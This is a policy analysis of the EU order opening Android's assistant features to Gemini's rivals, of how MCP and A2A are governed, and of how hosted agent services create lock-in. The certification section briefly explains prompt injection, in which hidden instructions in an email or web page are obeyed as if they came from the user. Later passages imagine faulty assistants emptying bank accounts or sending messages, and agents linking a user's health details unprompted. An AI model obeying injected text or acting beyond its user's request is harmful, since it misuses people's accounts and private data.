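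The two counts differ in how they treat access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail, Calendar and Maps. The draft listed this access as a separate feature, and Ribera Martínez counts it as one that was kept under a new name. The Commission now includes it in structured integration, together with access to everyone else's apps. The two counts therefore cover nearly the same obligations, and neither means that Google can keep Gmail closed to other assistants.

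### Free and equal access

Google must provide all eleven features for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must do the work itself instead of passing it on to those manufacturers. They do not have to add new chips, such as a low-power audio chip, to phones that lack them.

Rivals' access must also be as effective as that of Google's own services, including, Nibeaudeau notes, in ease of use, speed and energy consumption. Google may not add needless settings or extra steps, or reserve a feature for whichever app is the default assistant. It must provide full documentation, technical help and a way to test everything before launch. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features, rivals must get it as soon as Google's own services do.

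That last rule addresses a problem Samba's developers faced when they had to catch up each time Microsoft changed Windows. But ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argued that the draft amounted to public utility regulation and would weaken the incentive to innovate. Google can no longer be first with new Gemini functions of this kind on European Android phones, even for a few months, so it may launch some of them late in the EU or not at all.

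| Latest date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Provide the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time, in Android 19 |

The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. The final decision gives Google about a year for most of the work and two years for simultaneous wake words. Until the second deadline, someone who wants to say "Okay Nabu" for the lights and "Hey Google" for everything else may still have to choose between them. A year is short for changes to an operating system, but in that time Gemini will keep gaining users who get used to it.

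### How certification will work

The Commission accepts that some features are sensitive enough for Google to deny certain assistants access. Google may therefore set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five features marked in the table. These conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google may not add commercial ones.

According to Ribera Martínez, the conditions may require an assistant to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what a user wants. It may also have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers that arise when a model takes actions as well as generating text. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The developer may also have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and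 monitors how well its product withstands them.

The reasoning condition is the strangest of these because it has little to do with safety. An assistant that only follows a fixed set of commands might fail it and still be much less dangerous than a more capable one. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

Each application must get an answer within four weeks. A developer that applies on 1 May 2027 should have one by the end of the month, about two months before the features have to be ready.

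Independent certifiers will assess assistants alongside Google, so a rival won't have to depend entirely on its competitor's staff. But Ribera Martínez points out that Google approves these certifiers, can revoke a certification and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google may also suspend an assistant from the five features if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant is engaging in practices that could immediately harm users. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be. Google already disables apps remotely through Play Protect, which Ribera Martínez says has wrongly flagged harmless apps.

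In UK open banking, a regulator rather than the banks does this vetting. Google will have more say than those banks in deciding which of Gemini's competitors are fit to read people's messages and operate their apps. The short deadline and published criteria should prevent the crudest kinds of obstruction. They would do less to stop a certifier from interpreting a vague criterion strictly in the hope that Google will renew the certifier's approval.

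### Less public reporting and fewer named interfaces

Ribera Martínez has two more complaints, both about how outsiders will know whether Google is complying. She uses a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between "police patrols", in which a regulator looks for violations itself, and "fire alarms", in which it relies on the people affected to report them. Fire alarms are cheaper, but the people affected need information to notice a problem. She thinks the final decision moved from fire alarms towards police patrols.

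The draft required Google to provide a publishable version of every progress report, from the initial plan to the monthly and half-yearly updates. Under the final decision, Google must automatically provide one only for the last report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. The change has no obvious security benefit, since Google could have removed confidential details from the public versions anyway. A developer who learned in March 2027 that Google had misunderstood a requirement could object in time for Android 18, but by the time of the final report, the system may already be on phones.

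Her other complaint concerns APIs, the documented interfaces through which one program calls another. For wake words, the draft required Google to create an API or open an existing one, but the final text requires only that developers have "the ability to enrol a sound model". An outside developer can check whether a named interface exists and works as documented. Under the more general duty, Google can choose among several methods, some harder to find or less stable, and the Commission has to test whether the result is as good as what Gemini gets.

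The looser wording may still have some advantages. Microsoft spent years delivering documents that others could not easily use, so publishing an interface does not guarantee that it will be useful. A duty to achieve equal results is harder to satisfy with documents alone. If a rival assistant's wake word uses 15% of the battery and Gemini's uses 1%, anyone with two phones can show that access is unequal. Other differences, such as how often Android interrupts a background task, would be harder to prove. Google also still has a general duty to provide complete and accurate APIs where the measures call for them. Of the two changes, the loss of public reports seems more damaging.

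### The security case

Google argues that the order is dangerous because it bypasses the vetting that phone manufacturers usually do for any app that gets permissions deep in the system (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google also says that it repeatedly offered other solutions and that the Commission discounted extensive evidence of harm to users.

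Others made similar points about the draft. Apple (2026), which has reason to fear a similar order, warned of accidental recordings by always-listening assistants, risks from broad data access and from letting assistants act in apps, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), imagines several assistants listening at once, draining the battery and sending private data to their makers, some of which might use it for advertising. He also writes that Google is not allowed to check these assistants, which is wrong for the five features that can require certification.

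It is closer to the truth about ambient data, because an assistant can monitor a phone's microphone, camera and screen without being certified, though these are about the most private things on the phone. The Commission relies on data protection law and on the user's consent, under the same conditions that apply to Google. Google also keeps its general right to take strictly necessary measures to protect the system. The equal conditions are also useful because Google cannot easily demand a stern warning for a rival's access to the microphone unless it shows one for Gemini too. But people often agree to consent requests without reading them, and someone who has just installed an assistant wants it to work.

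Nibeaudeau replies that Gemini already has these powers, so the order mainly changes who decides which other assistants get them. This is a good answer to the claim that the features are too dangerous for anyone to have, but a weaker one to the worry about how many companies will have them. If five companies can read everything on a phone instead of one, attackers can target whichever has the weakest defences.

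Home Assistant's experience also shows that refusing access can make a phone less safe. Its developers asked for full microphone access because Google would not let them use the isolated process, which cannot send sound anywhere before it detects the wake word. Opening that process to others should reduce how much audio such apps can collect.

The disagreement is therefore more about who should check assistants than about whether to check them. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, criticized the EU's plans. It proposed opening ordinary app functions to everyone and requiring certification for deep access under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission adopted a similar division between ordinary and sensitive features but gave Google much of the certifying, whereas EPICENTER's version would have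 relied on public rules that Google does not write. The drawback of EPICENTER's version is that most duties under the Act apply only from December 2027, after Android 18 is due.

Gruber thinks Google will most likely build everything the order requires and no major assistant will use it, because the order covers one operating system in one region. Something similar happened when the DMA made Apple allow other companies' browser engines, the software that displays web pages, on iPhones. Apple built the necessary interfaces, but nobody has released an engine that uses them. AI companies have more reason to use Android's features, because they can add a wake word without writing a new product and most Europeans with a phone have Android. Home Assistant already plans to use the audio chip. Gruber also says Google might remove Gemini's special access in Europe instead of sharing it, though he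 doubts the decision permits this.

### The contrast with Apple

The Commission had been much stricter about gatekeepers' discretion in March 2025, when it specified how Apple must connect iPhones to other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. It held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and it read the exception for "integrity" narrowly. EU lawmakers had considered and rejected letting gatekeepers refuse access on cybersecurity and data protection grounds. The Commission also held that Apple could not refuse other companies merely because it did not trust them, since nobody outside Apple could verify its trust and, "[a]bsent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

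Ribera Martínez considers the Android decision a blatant contradiction of this. Several of the certification criteria do come close to being tests of whether a developer is trustworthy. She thinks it more likely that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than headphones. That would be sensible, since faulty headphones might reveal a few notifications, but a faulty assistant with screen automation could empty a bank account or send embarrassing messages to all its owner's contacts.

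Greater risk can justify a check, but not necessarily one that Google runs. The two decisions could still be consistent if Google's criteria prove precise enough that an outsider could apply them and reach the same result. "Adequately hardened" is not yet that precise, and much will depend on the final terms in May 2027.

The timing also differs from Apple's case, where the Commission was correcting a system that already worked badly for rivals. With Android, as Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* observes, it is trying to keep the market for phone assistants open before one of them becomes dominant. The Commission decided Sun's complaint about Windows servers and the case about Android's contracts after the leading product had won. This time it has acted while people are still choosing their assistants, though Gemini has the advantage of coming with the phone.

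### The appeal and the next steps

On 29 September 2026 Google said it had appealed against the Android decision and a separate order to share search data. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the orders would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google says Android is already open. The case is before the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

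An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to keep working towards the 2027 deadline unless the judges order otherwise. If they take as long as they did over the contracts case, almost four years, they would rule on the new decision in 2030, about three years after rival assistants should have gained access. If Google won at that point, people would lose features they were using.

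Google had to send the Commission its plans within two months of the decision. Its draft terms for certifying assistants are due on 1 February 2027, and other companies can then comment on them. Google has separately announced that from 2027 every Android developer must verify their identity with the company before people can install their apps, including apps from outside the Play Store. This requirement could give Google another form of control.

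## Who decides what goes into MCP and A2A

Two lead maintainers, both Anthropic employees, have the final say over what goes into MCP. A committee of eight companies, on which Google has one vote, decides what goes into A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts both protocols but does not decide what they contain, and engineers from competing companies write them together. No company owns either protocol the way Google owns Android. Google decides what goes into Android, so rival AI assistants needed an EU order to get the same access as Gemini.

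### How the protocols reached the foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as an internal project at Anthropic, which published it in November 2024. The project adopted its first formal rules on who makes decisions in July 2025. By the end of that year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, so Anthropic's competitors were relying on a protocol that Anthropic owned.

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) with three donated projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic gave MCP, OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents, and the payments company Block gave goose, an agent program. Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged". Keeping it unchanged spared contributors a disruption but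 also left Anthropic's engineers with the powers they already had.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as partners. In August 2025, IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. A year later, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the AAIF, the foundation's specialised body for agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

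### What the foundation's board controls

The AAIF sells membership in tiers. The top tier, Platinum, is limited to eight companies and costs $350,000 for those that already belong to the Linux Foundation. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight places at the launch. Each place includes a seat on the governing board, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects among the benefits.

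Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) pay $200,000 each and together elect one board member. Zhong Wu of the online shopping company Shopify took that seat in January 2026. The AAIF started with 18 Gold members, who would pay a total of $3.6 million at the prices on its membership page, more than the $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and their listed benefits do not include a board seat.

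Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join the foundation for free as associates, but they get no vote or board seat. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), it had 305 members by October 2026, and its newest associates included the browser maker Mozilla and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Associates can take part in technical work and propose new working groups. But NIST, which doesn't sell agents, has less formal say than a company that buys a Gold membership.

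A technical committee reviews projects proposed to the Agentic AI Foundation. It has one representative from each Platinum member (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). A project needs votes from more than half of all committee members (at least five of the eight) before it goes to the board (Agentic AI Foundation, *Project Proposals*). David Nalley, who became chair of the board in February 2026, works for AWS. The committee's chair, David Soria Parra of Anthropic, is also one of MCP's two lead maintainers.

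The board and the committee can decide whether to host a competitor alongside MCP. They can also make it easier for small projects to join. Until recently, only projects already in wide use could join, but in September Surtani (2026) announced an entry stage for early projects. However, nothing in MCP's rules gives the board a vote on the specification, which MCP's maintainers control.

### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

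Anyone can suggest a change to MCP. Bug fixes need only an ordinary review, but a new feature needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes the design and the reasons for it. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require the author to first persuade one of the project's working groups to sponsor the proposal, and to build a working prototype. The sponsor then puts the proposal on the agenda of the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or send it back with comments. If they accept it, the author must still supply the finished specification text and a reference implementation. If the proposal changes how the protocol behaves, somebody must also write an automated test for it.

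A proposal becomes dormant if nobody sponsors it within 180 days. One that does not fit the roadmap waits longer and must meet a higher standard. Many ideas can therefore fail without anyone voting against them, and companies that pay engineers to attend working groups have an advantage well before the core maintainers meet.

MCP's governance page lists two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers. Their employers appear in project announcements such as MCP's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) and in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

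| Maintainer | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Clare Liguori | Core | AWS |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core | Microsoft |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Google |

Anthropic employs half of the core group, which includes the leads. The other half works for four of Anthropic's competitors or partners, and all five companies are Platinum members of the AAIF. The foundation and the protocol have separate rules, but much the same companies influence both.

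### The lead maintainers' powers

A lead maintainer can veto any decision by the other maintainers. The leads also appoint and remove core maintainers. They hold their own role for life, and the project calls it "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open source. If one lead leaves, the other chooses the successor. If no lead remains, the core maintainers have 30 days to choose one.

Model Context Protocol's lead maintainers have a veto that the other maintainers cannot override. They should explain their reasoning in public, and the project's page on contributor roles describes them as acting only on contested governance decisions or when the core maintainers cannot agree. The governance page, which sets out the veto, does not limit it to those cases.

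Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to these rules. The proposal then needs at least five days for comments, approval by two-thirds of all core maintainers in a recorded vote, and the consent of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally owns MCP. There are eight core maintainers, so a change needs six votes, and the four who work for Anthropic need at least two votes from other companies. The four from other companies cannot call a vote on abolishing the veto.

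The two-thirds rule on its own offers less protection than it seems to, because the leads can appoint new members. If they appointed four more Anthropic engineers, the group would have twelve members, and Anthropic's eight would be exactly two-thirds. LF Projects could still refuse the amendment, and other companies would notice and might well stop contributing.

Soria Parra wrote and sponsored these rules in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), four days before the AAIF's launch. He argued that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the project unstable, and that electing a new lead could be slow and disruptive. The first argument is sensible, since dozens of people could otherwise keep reopening the rules, but it does not explain why a majority of the core maintainers should be unable to propose an amendment.

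The case for having a lead at all is better, because a small group with one clear authority can keep a design coherent, and Soria Parra helped invent MCP. The governance page mentions the programming language Python as a model. Python's creator served as its lead for decades, but after he stepped down in 2018, its developers moved to an elected council.

### Seats for people and seats for companies

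Seats in MCP's core group belong to individuals and have no term limit. If McCaffrey left Microsoft for Anthropic, she would keep her seat, leaving Microsoft with nobody in the group and Anthropic with five of the eight members. Delimarsky has already moved from Microsoft to Anthropic, as Model Context Protocol noted when he became a lead.

The rule helps because Microsoft cannot replace McCaffrey with someone more obedient if she votes against its wishes. The project also expects maintainers to put its interests before any employer's. But a company can still influence an engineer whose salary it pays, and the rule applies regardless of employer, so it doesn't limit how many seats one company can hold. Under Kubernetes's one-third limit, Anthropic could hold two of the eight seats.

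MCP has one rule about employers. When a working group dispute reaches the core maintainers, the maintainer who settles it must not work for the same organisation as any of the parties. No similar rule stops a lead maintainer from vetoing a proposal that would hurt Anthropic.

A2A takes the opposite approach and gives its seats to companies. The governance document of Agent2Agent, as it stood in March 2026, names these members of its steering committee:

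| Company | Representative | AAIF membership |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Todd Segal | Platinum |
| Microsoft | Darrel Miller | Platinum |
| AWS | Abhimanyu Siwach | Platinum |
| Cisco | Luca Muscariello | Gold |
| Salesforce | Stephen Petschulat | Gold |
| ServiceNow | Sean Hughes | Gold |
| SAP | Sivakumar N. | Gold |
| IBM | Kate Blair | Gold |

Each company can replace its representative at any time. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority. No member has a veto. The committee can make decisions at a meeting only if at least half its members attend, so if only four come, three votes are enough. A vote held outside a meeting requires five votes in favor.

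Google has less formal power over A2A than Anthropic's employees have over MCP. It needs the support of at least two other companies, and usually more, to get the decision it wants. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a seat on the A2A committee. But the committee's eight companies all sell software or services to large organisations, and it has no seats for small developers or for the people whose tasks the agents carry out.

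These company seats are meant to be temporary. The document describes them as a "startup phase" that ends 18 months after the project began, or at another time the committee chooses. Counting from June 2025, that would be late December 2026. The committee also decides on the permanent arrangement that follows, which could be elections or something close to the present system.

### A change that Anthropic opposes

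Suppose the bookkeeper's employer wants a complete record of what its employees' agents do. Engineers at several companies propose requiring every MCP application to be able to export its tool calls in a standard format. In this invented case, Anthropic dislikes the idea because customers could take their history to a rival assistant. A working group sponsors the proposal, and five of the eight core maintainers support it, including one who works for Anthropic.

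If one of MCP's leads vetoes a proposed export rule, saying that the exported files could expose private data, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the concern is sincere. Supporters can revise and resubmit the proposal, but the lead can veto it again. The veto keeps the text out of the official specification, but supporters can still use what they have written, because contributors to MCP retain the copyright in their work and license it to everyone under the Apache licence. The version without the export rule keeps the name "Model Context Protocol".

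The supporters can then turn the rule into an extension, an optional addition that an application and a server use only if both support it. The core maintainers must approve an official extension, and the lead can also veto it. But anyone can publish an unofficial one without permission, under an internet domain they own, with an identifier such as `com.example/activity-export`. They can choose their own licence, whereas official extensions must use Apache. *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) bars outsiders from using "MCP" in a way that suggests the project endorses their work.

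Anthropic can leave the extension out of Claude, and a record of tool calls is not much use if the assistant does not produce it. Supporters can apply pressure only by requiring the extension on their own servers, which may refuse applications that lack it. If Microsoft and Google required it on the servers for their email and documents, people who use Claude at work would lose access to those services until Anthropic added it. This would also annoy Microsoft's and Google's own customers, so the two companies would have to care a great deal about the extension to do it. A small company that tried this would probably lose users.

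As a last resort, the supporters could fork the specification. The Apache licence lets them copy all of it, add the export rule and publish the result, as long as they keep the required notices. Anthropic cannot take back the text it has already licensed. The fork would need a different name, because the Linux Foundation's trademark policies apply to the original one. For the AAIF to host the fork, the supporters would need five votes on the technical committee and then the board's approval. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS would supply four votes, so the supporters would also have to persuade Block, Bloomberg or Cloudflare.

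Even with a new home, the fork would need users. More than 10,000 public MCP servers existed when the AAIF launched, and their owners would have to support two protocols or choose between them. Four companies with popular assistants and the largest clouds could probably get many of them to adopt the fork. As with Kubernetes, a start-up's fork would be much less of a threat, so the right to fork protects small developers mainly when Anthropic's biggest competitors want the same thing.

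### What the extensions framework changes

Companies were adding extensions to MCP before 2026, but without a settled procedure. The revision of 28 July 2026 made extensions an official part of the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an official extension passes through up to three stages: Experimental, Beta and Stable. Core maintainers approve each move to a new stage, but the extension's own maintainers can change it between moves without asking them.

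This moves some everyday decisions away from the core group, whose reviews often take months, according to Alexander. But core maintainers can still modify or withdraw an official extension, and the leads can veto the core maintainers' decisions.

The framework also makes it harder for one company to get its own design declared standard. To become Stable, an extension needs an automated test and two independent implementations that work together, one in an application and one in a server, so a feature that only one company has built cannot qualify.

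No such test applies to unofficial extensions. A company can publish one without asking its competitors, as the supporters of the export rule could, and can add it to its own product first. That freedom helps a newcomer with a good idea, but it probably helps the maker of a popular assistant more, because developers will write for its extension whether or not the project ever approves it. Microsoft used its own additions to Java similarly. MCP at least requires every extension's identifier to start with a prefix. Official extensions use the project's own prefix, and the rules recommend that other authors use a domain they own. If they do, developers can see that the feature is not part of the standard, which Microsoft's tools did not make clear.

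Extensions are off by default in the software kits that developers use to build MCP products, and each kit's maintainers can decline to support any extension. This protects developers from unwanted additions, but a feature that moves from the core protocol to an extension may reach fewer people, even if nobody objects to it.

### What the deprecation policy changes

Maintainers can also harm a company by removing a feature it depends on. In March 2025 MCP added batching, which let programs send several requests in one message, then removed it in the next revision, in June, without a warning period. Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, cites this removal to argue for the twelve-month minimum warning period that now applies.

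Anyone who wants to retire a feature must explain in a written proposal why it should go and what developers should use instead. The core maintainers then vote on the proposal. If they approve it, the feature stays for twelve months after the release of the revision that marks it as deprecated. The core maintainers can then remove it without a second proposal or keep it longer. They can shorten the period to 90 days only for an active security risk that they cannot fix another way, such as a flaw that attackers already exploit.

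The twelve-month support period for old versions was a compromise. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that had built MCP products called indefinite support "corrosive tech debt", and the maintainers were reluctant to promise more than a year because the field was moving so fast. Twelve months is much better than three for a small developer with one or two engineers, but they may still have to rewrite a working product every year or two.

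The policy limits only sudden removals. A lead can still veto a new feature or the removal of an old one. The policy is also an ordinary project rule, so the same maintainers could later replace it, but they would have to do so through a public proposal, which would give other companies time to object.

The first uses of the policy show how a technical clean-up can affect competition. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) deprecates three features, including one called sampling. Sampling lets an MCP server request that the user's application run a prompt on the user's own AI model, so a small toolmaker can offer AI features without paying for a model. The recommended replacement is to connect directly to a model provider.

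That change suits companies that sell access to models, as all five employers of MCP's core maintainers do. But low use may be the whole explanation, since the policy lets maintainers retire a feature that hardly anyone uses. Sampling has to keep working until at least July 2027. A toolmaker who relies on it has no vote on the decision, though, and could preserve it only by persuading the maintainers to reverse course or by joining a fork.

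### Whether a large funder has lost a dispute

There is no well-known case of a lead maintainer using the veto, or of a major funder openly opposing a change to MCP or A2A and being outvoted. A few decisions come close.

The July 2026 revision of MCP replaced much of Anthropic's earlier design. Van Gent, who works for Google, led the proposal to make the protocol stateless, which removed sessions and the exchange of messages that used to open every connection. Anthropic's leads could have stopped this to protect their company's original work, but Soria Parra welcomed the result as MCP's most important release since it began to support remote servers. The change shows that a competitor's engineer can reshape the protocol when the leads agree with him, but not what happens when they disagree.

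AWS had a mixed result with Tasks, a feature it contributed to MCP for long-running jobs. Tasks was added to the core protocol as an experiment in November 2025. After companies had tried it in real products, the maintainers redesigned it and moved it to an extension, so anyone who had built on the first version had to rewrite their code. AWS vice-president Swami Sivasubramanian still praised the outcome in MCP's release announcement and presented Tasks as one of the first official extensions.

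OpenAI had built its own way for tools to show buttons, forms and charts inside ChatGPT. It then worked with Anthropic to combine this with a community project into MCP Apps, which became MCP's first official extension in January 2026. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral structure for the collaboration. That structure may well have helped, but both companies clearly benefited too, because developers could now write one interface for ChatGPT and Claude. IBM gave up more when it merged its protocol into A2A. It now has a seat on A2A's steering committee, although it was not one of the seven founding companies.

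All of these decisions ended in agreement, but published votes don't show why. The companies may want similar things at this stage, because they all gain when MCP is reliable and cheap to run. Or engineers may avoid proposing changes they expect a lead or a large employer to reject, so the veto has an effect even when nobody uses it.

Smaller companies offer some evidence for the more favorable reading. Enrico Toniato, whose company Manufact hosts thousands of MCP servers, said the July revision proved that the maintainers listen to the community. His praise appeared in the project's own announcement, where the project had no reason to include complaints. Stateless servers also helped both Manufact and the big cloud companies. A harder test would be a proposal that helps small developers or users but makes a lead maintainer's employer lose customers, as the export rule would.

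## How the products built around MCP could lock developers in

A developer can follow MCP exactly and still find it hard to leave the company whose model they use. MCP connects an agent to its tools, but somebody also has to run the agent, store its memory and help people find the tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic increasingly provide these services themselves, and MCP's rules give its maintainers no authority over how they do so.

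### Why open protocols might spread power

In July 2025 Moure and colleagues argued that AI companies would compete less on their models, which were becoming alike, and more on context, or what an assistant knows about its user and the user's work. Each conversation and uploaded file makes the assistant more useful, which attracts more users, who bring more data. They compare a model without context to a borrowed phone, which works well but has none of the borrower's contacts, messages or logins.

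If all that context is inside ChatGPT, a user who leaves has to start again. MCP offers a way around this because an independent application can gather the context itself from the user's mail, documents and code, then send it to any model. In a preface to *Protocols and Power*, O'Reilly's reprint of the essay, Strauss quotes his co-author Tim O'Reilly, who compares a few central AI providers to a railway that sends all traffic through its hubs, and many models connected by shared protocols to roads.

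Moure and colleagues do not think a protocol can resist capture by dominant AI firms on its own. Email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate both email and browsers. The researchers therefore call for three measures to support a protocol.

The first is free access to users' data for accredited developers, starting with data held by EU-designated gatekeepers and the major AI model providers. Unlike the standard records in open banking, context includes code, conversations and patterns of behaviour, so someone would have to define what counts as "core user context".

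The second is portable memory, which a user could take from one assistant to another. Moure and colleagues think the technology is the easier part, since MCP servers that store memories already exist, but there is no accepted security standard or way to accredit the companies that handle the data. They point to FDX, a standard for sharing US bank data, as proof that a common interface can include such security requirements.

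The third is a set of rules on data use. An assistant could use the fact that someone is vegetarian to recommend a restaurant, but nobody could use a therapy-like conversation to target advertising. Users could inspect and delete what an assistant remembers, and it would not remember sensitive questions unless the user agreed.

These rules matter because portable memory puts privacy at risk. In an example from New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later, while helping with an application for disability accommodations, the agent draws on that request to recommend insurance coverage. The user never told it to connect the two. If memories also travelled between companies, more companies could learn about the user's health, and the user might not know which ones. Opening up data before anyone can enforce the rules would therefore make privacy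 worse, at least for a while.

### Features outside the protocol

O'Reilly and Strauss's AI Disclosures Project became more worried after Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025. The project's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* warns, "Control the builders, and you control the standard." A company could leave the open protocol unchanged and make its own products hard to do without, as with Android's closed services.

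An early example was tool search. If an application connects to 300 tools and each description has 150 words, the model has to read 45,000 words before it gets to the user's request. Tool search lets the model look up only the few descriptions it needs. A few days before donating MCP, Anthropic added tool search to its own developer kit rather than to the protocol, so Claude could handle the same MCP servers more efficiently than a client without it.

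The project doubts that Anthropic was trying to gain an advantage over other clients, and this feature is a fairly mild case. Toolmakers didn't have to change their servers for it, and OpenAI now offers its own tool search. But a small company that writes its own client has to build tool search itself or do without it.

OpenAI's Apps SDK let other companies put their apps inside ChatGPT. It worked with ordinary MCP servers, but the part that displayed the apps relied on poorly documented features that OpenAI had not designed for other clients. A hotel company that built a booking map for ChatGPT might have had to build another for Claude.

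The shared MCP Apps extension largely fixed this. When it became official in January, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code already supported it. By April, Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) also listed Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Postman. OpenAI now tells developers to build for the shared standard first and to use ChatGPT's own functions only for what it does not cover.

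The shared standard still does not cover everything ChatGPT offers. In March 2026 OpenAI added functions that let an app open files from a user's ChatGPT library and save new ones there. An app that depends on them will lose a feature in Claude. In the forum post *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a developer who tried to use only the shared standard reported that some content did not load until they added an OpenAI-specific setting. One forum post is weak evidence, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now label part of that setting "legacy". The gap between ChatGPT and the standard seems to close and reopen as OpenAI adds features. That is better than a permanent gap, but it gives ChatGPT a head start each time.

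### Agents that run on the provider's servers

An agent's loop is the program that passes tool calls and results between the model and its tools. Developers used to run it on their own machines. This was slow for long tasks because the loop had to send the whole conversation back to the model after every tool call.

OpenAI began running the agent loop on its own servers with its Responses API in March 2025. Google followed that December with the Interactions API, and Anthropic now has Claude Managed Agents. In September 2026, OpenAI launched the Agents API, a fuller service that can keep an agent working for days and split a job among several subagents (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

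Developers have good reasons to use these services. One customer in OpenAI's announcement said its agent's score on an evaluation had risen from 0.71 to 0.85. OpenAI was unlikely to quote a disappointed customer in a sales announcement, but it plausibly runs agents better than most start-ups can. It charges for the model and tools that agents use, with no separate fee for the Agents API.

OpenAI and Anthropic let a customer keep the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent runs commands and edits files, on the customer's own infrastructure. The provider still runs the loop, as The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* stresses, and keeps the record of the session. According to OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation, even a customer with its own sandbox can't use the option under which OpenAI keeps no data. Anthropic has the same restriction.

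Developers can decline all this and keep their own loop, but they may miss new features. Çevik and Schmid write in *Interactions API* that Google expects its most advanced functions for long-running agents to arrive "exclusively" on that API, while the older interface will keep getting mainstream Gemini models. Developers can also use the Interactions API for simple model calls without hosting an agent with Google, but they would still be writing for Google's own interface.

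### Changing the model behind an agent

Suppose Ines has built a customer service agent for a furniture shop. It reads a complaint, looks up the order through the shop's MCP server, searches the web for delivery delays and drafts a reply. A manager has to approve any refund above €100. The agent uses Claude, and Ines wants to switch to a cheaper OpenAI model.

If the loop runs on Ines's own machine, her program already holds the conversations, calls the MCP server and enforces the refund rule. To switch providers, she has to change the code that calls the model, because providers format messages and tool calls differently. She then adjusts her instructions to suit the new model and reruns her tests. Open Responses, an open specification based on OpenAI's interface, is meant to reduce the code changes by letting developers write a request once for several providers. InfoQ (2026) lists Hugging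 Face, OpenRouter and Vercel among its early adopters, and quotes a commenter who found it "slightly ironic, but practical" to base an open standard on OpenAI's product.

A developer who used Anthropic's hosted service would have more work to do to switch away from Claude. The models listed in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* are all versions of Claude, so she would have to leave the service to use any other model.

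| Part of the agent | Loop on her machine | Loop hosted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's MCP server | Keep | Keep, but reconnect it and set up its login again |
| Code that calls the model | Change | Replace |
| The loop, including error recovery and shortening of long conversations | Keep | Rebuild, or adopt another provider's |
| Web search and file tools | Keep, if they are her own | Replace |
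| Refund approvals and scheduled runs | Keep | Set up again |
| Past conversations and memories | Keep | Export and convert |
| Unfinished jobs | Continue with the new model | Finish before leaving, or restart |
| Instructions and tests | Revise | Revise |

In either case, MCP saves her from rewriting the connection to the shop's orders. Most of the extra work in the right-hand column is on things MCP does not cover.

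Ines can download the full history of each session from Anthropic, and the company's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export. Leaving OpenAI could be harder. When a conversation gets too long, its Responses API can compress it in a way that removes tool results and reasoning, leaving what Techzine calls a "black box", whereas Google keeps the full history readable. However, the code for OpenAI's loop is open source, so a developer who leaves the Agents API can at least study how it worked.

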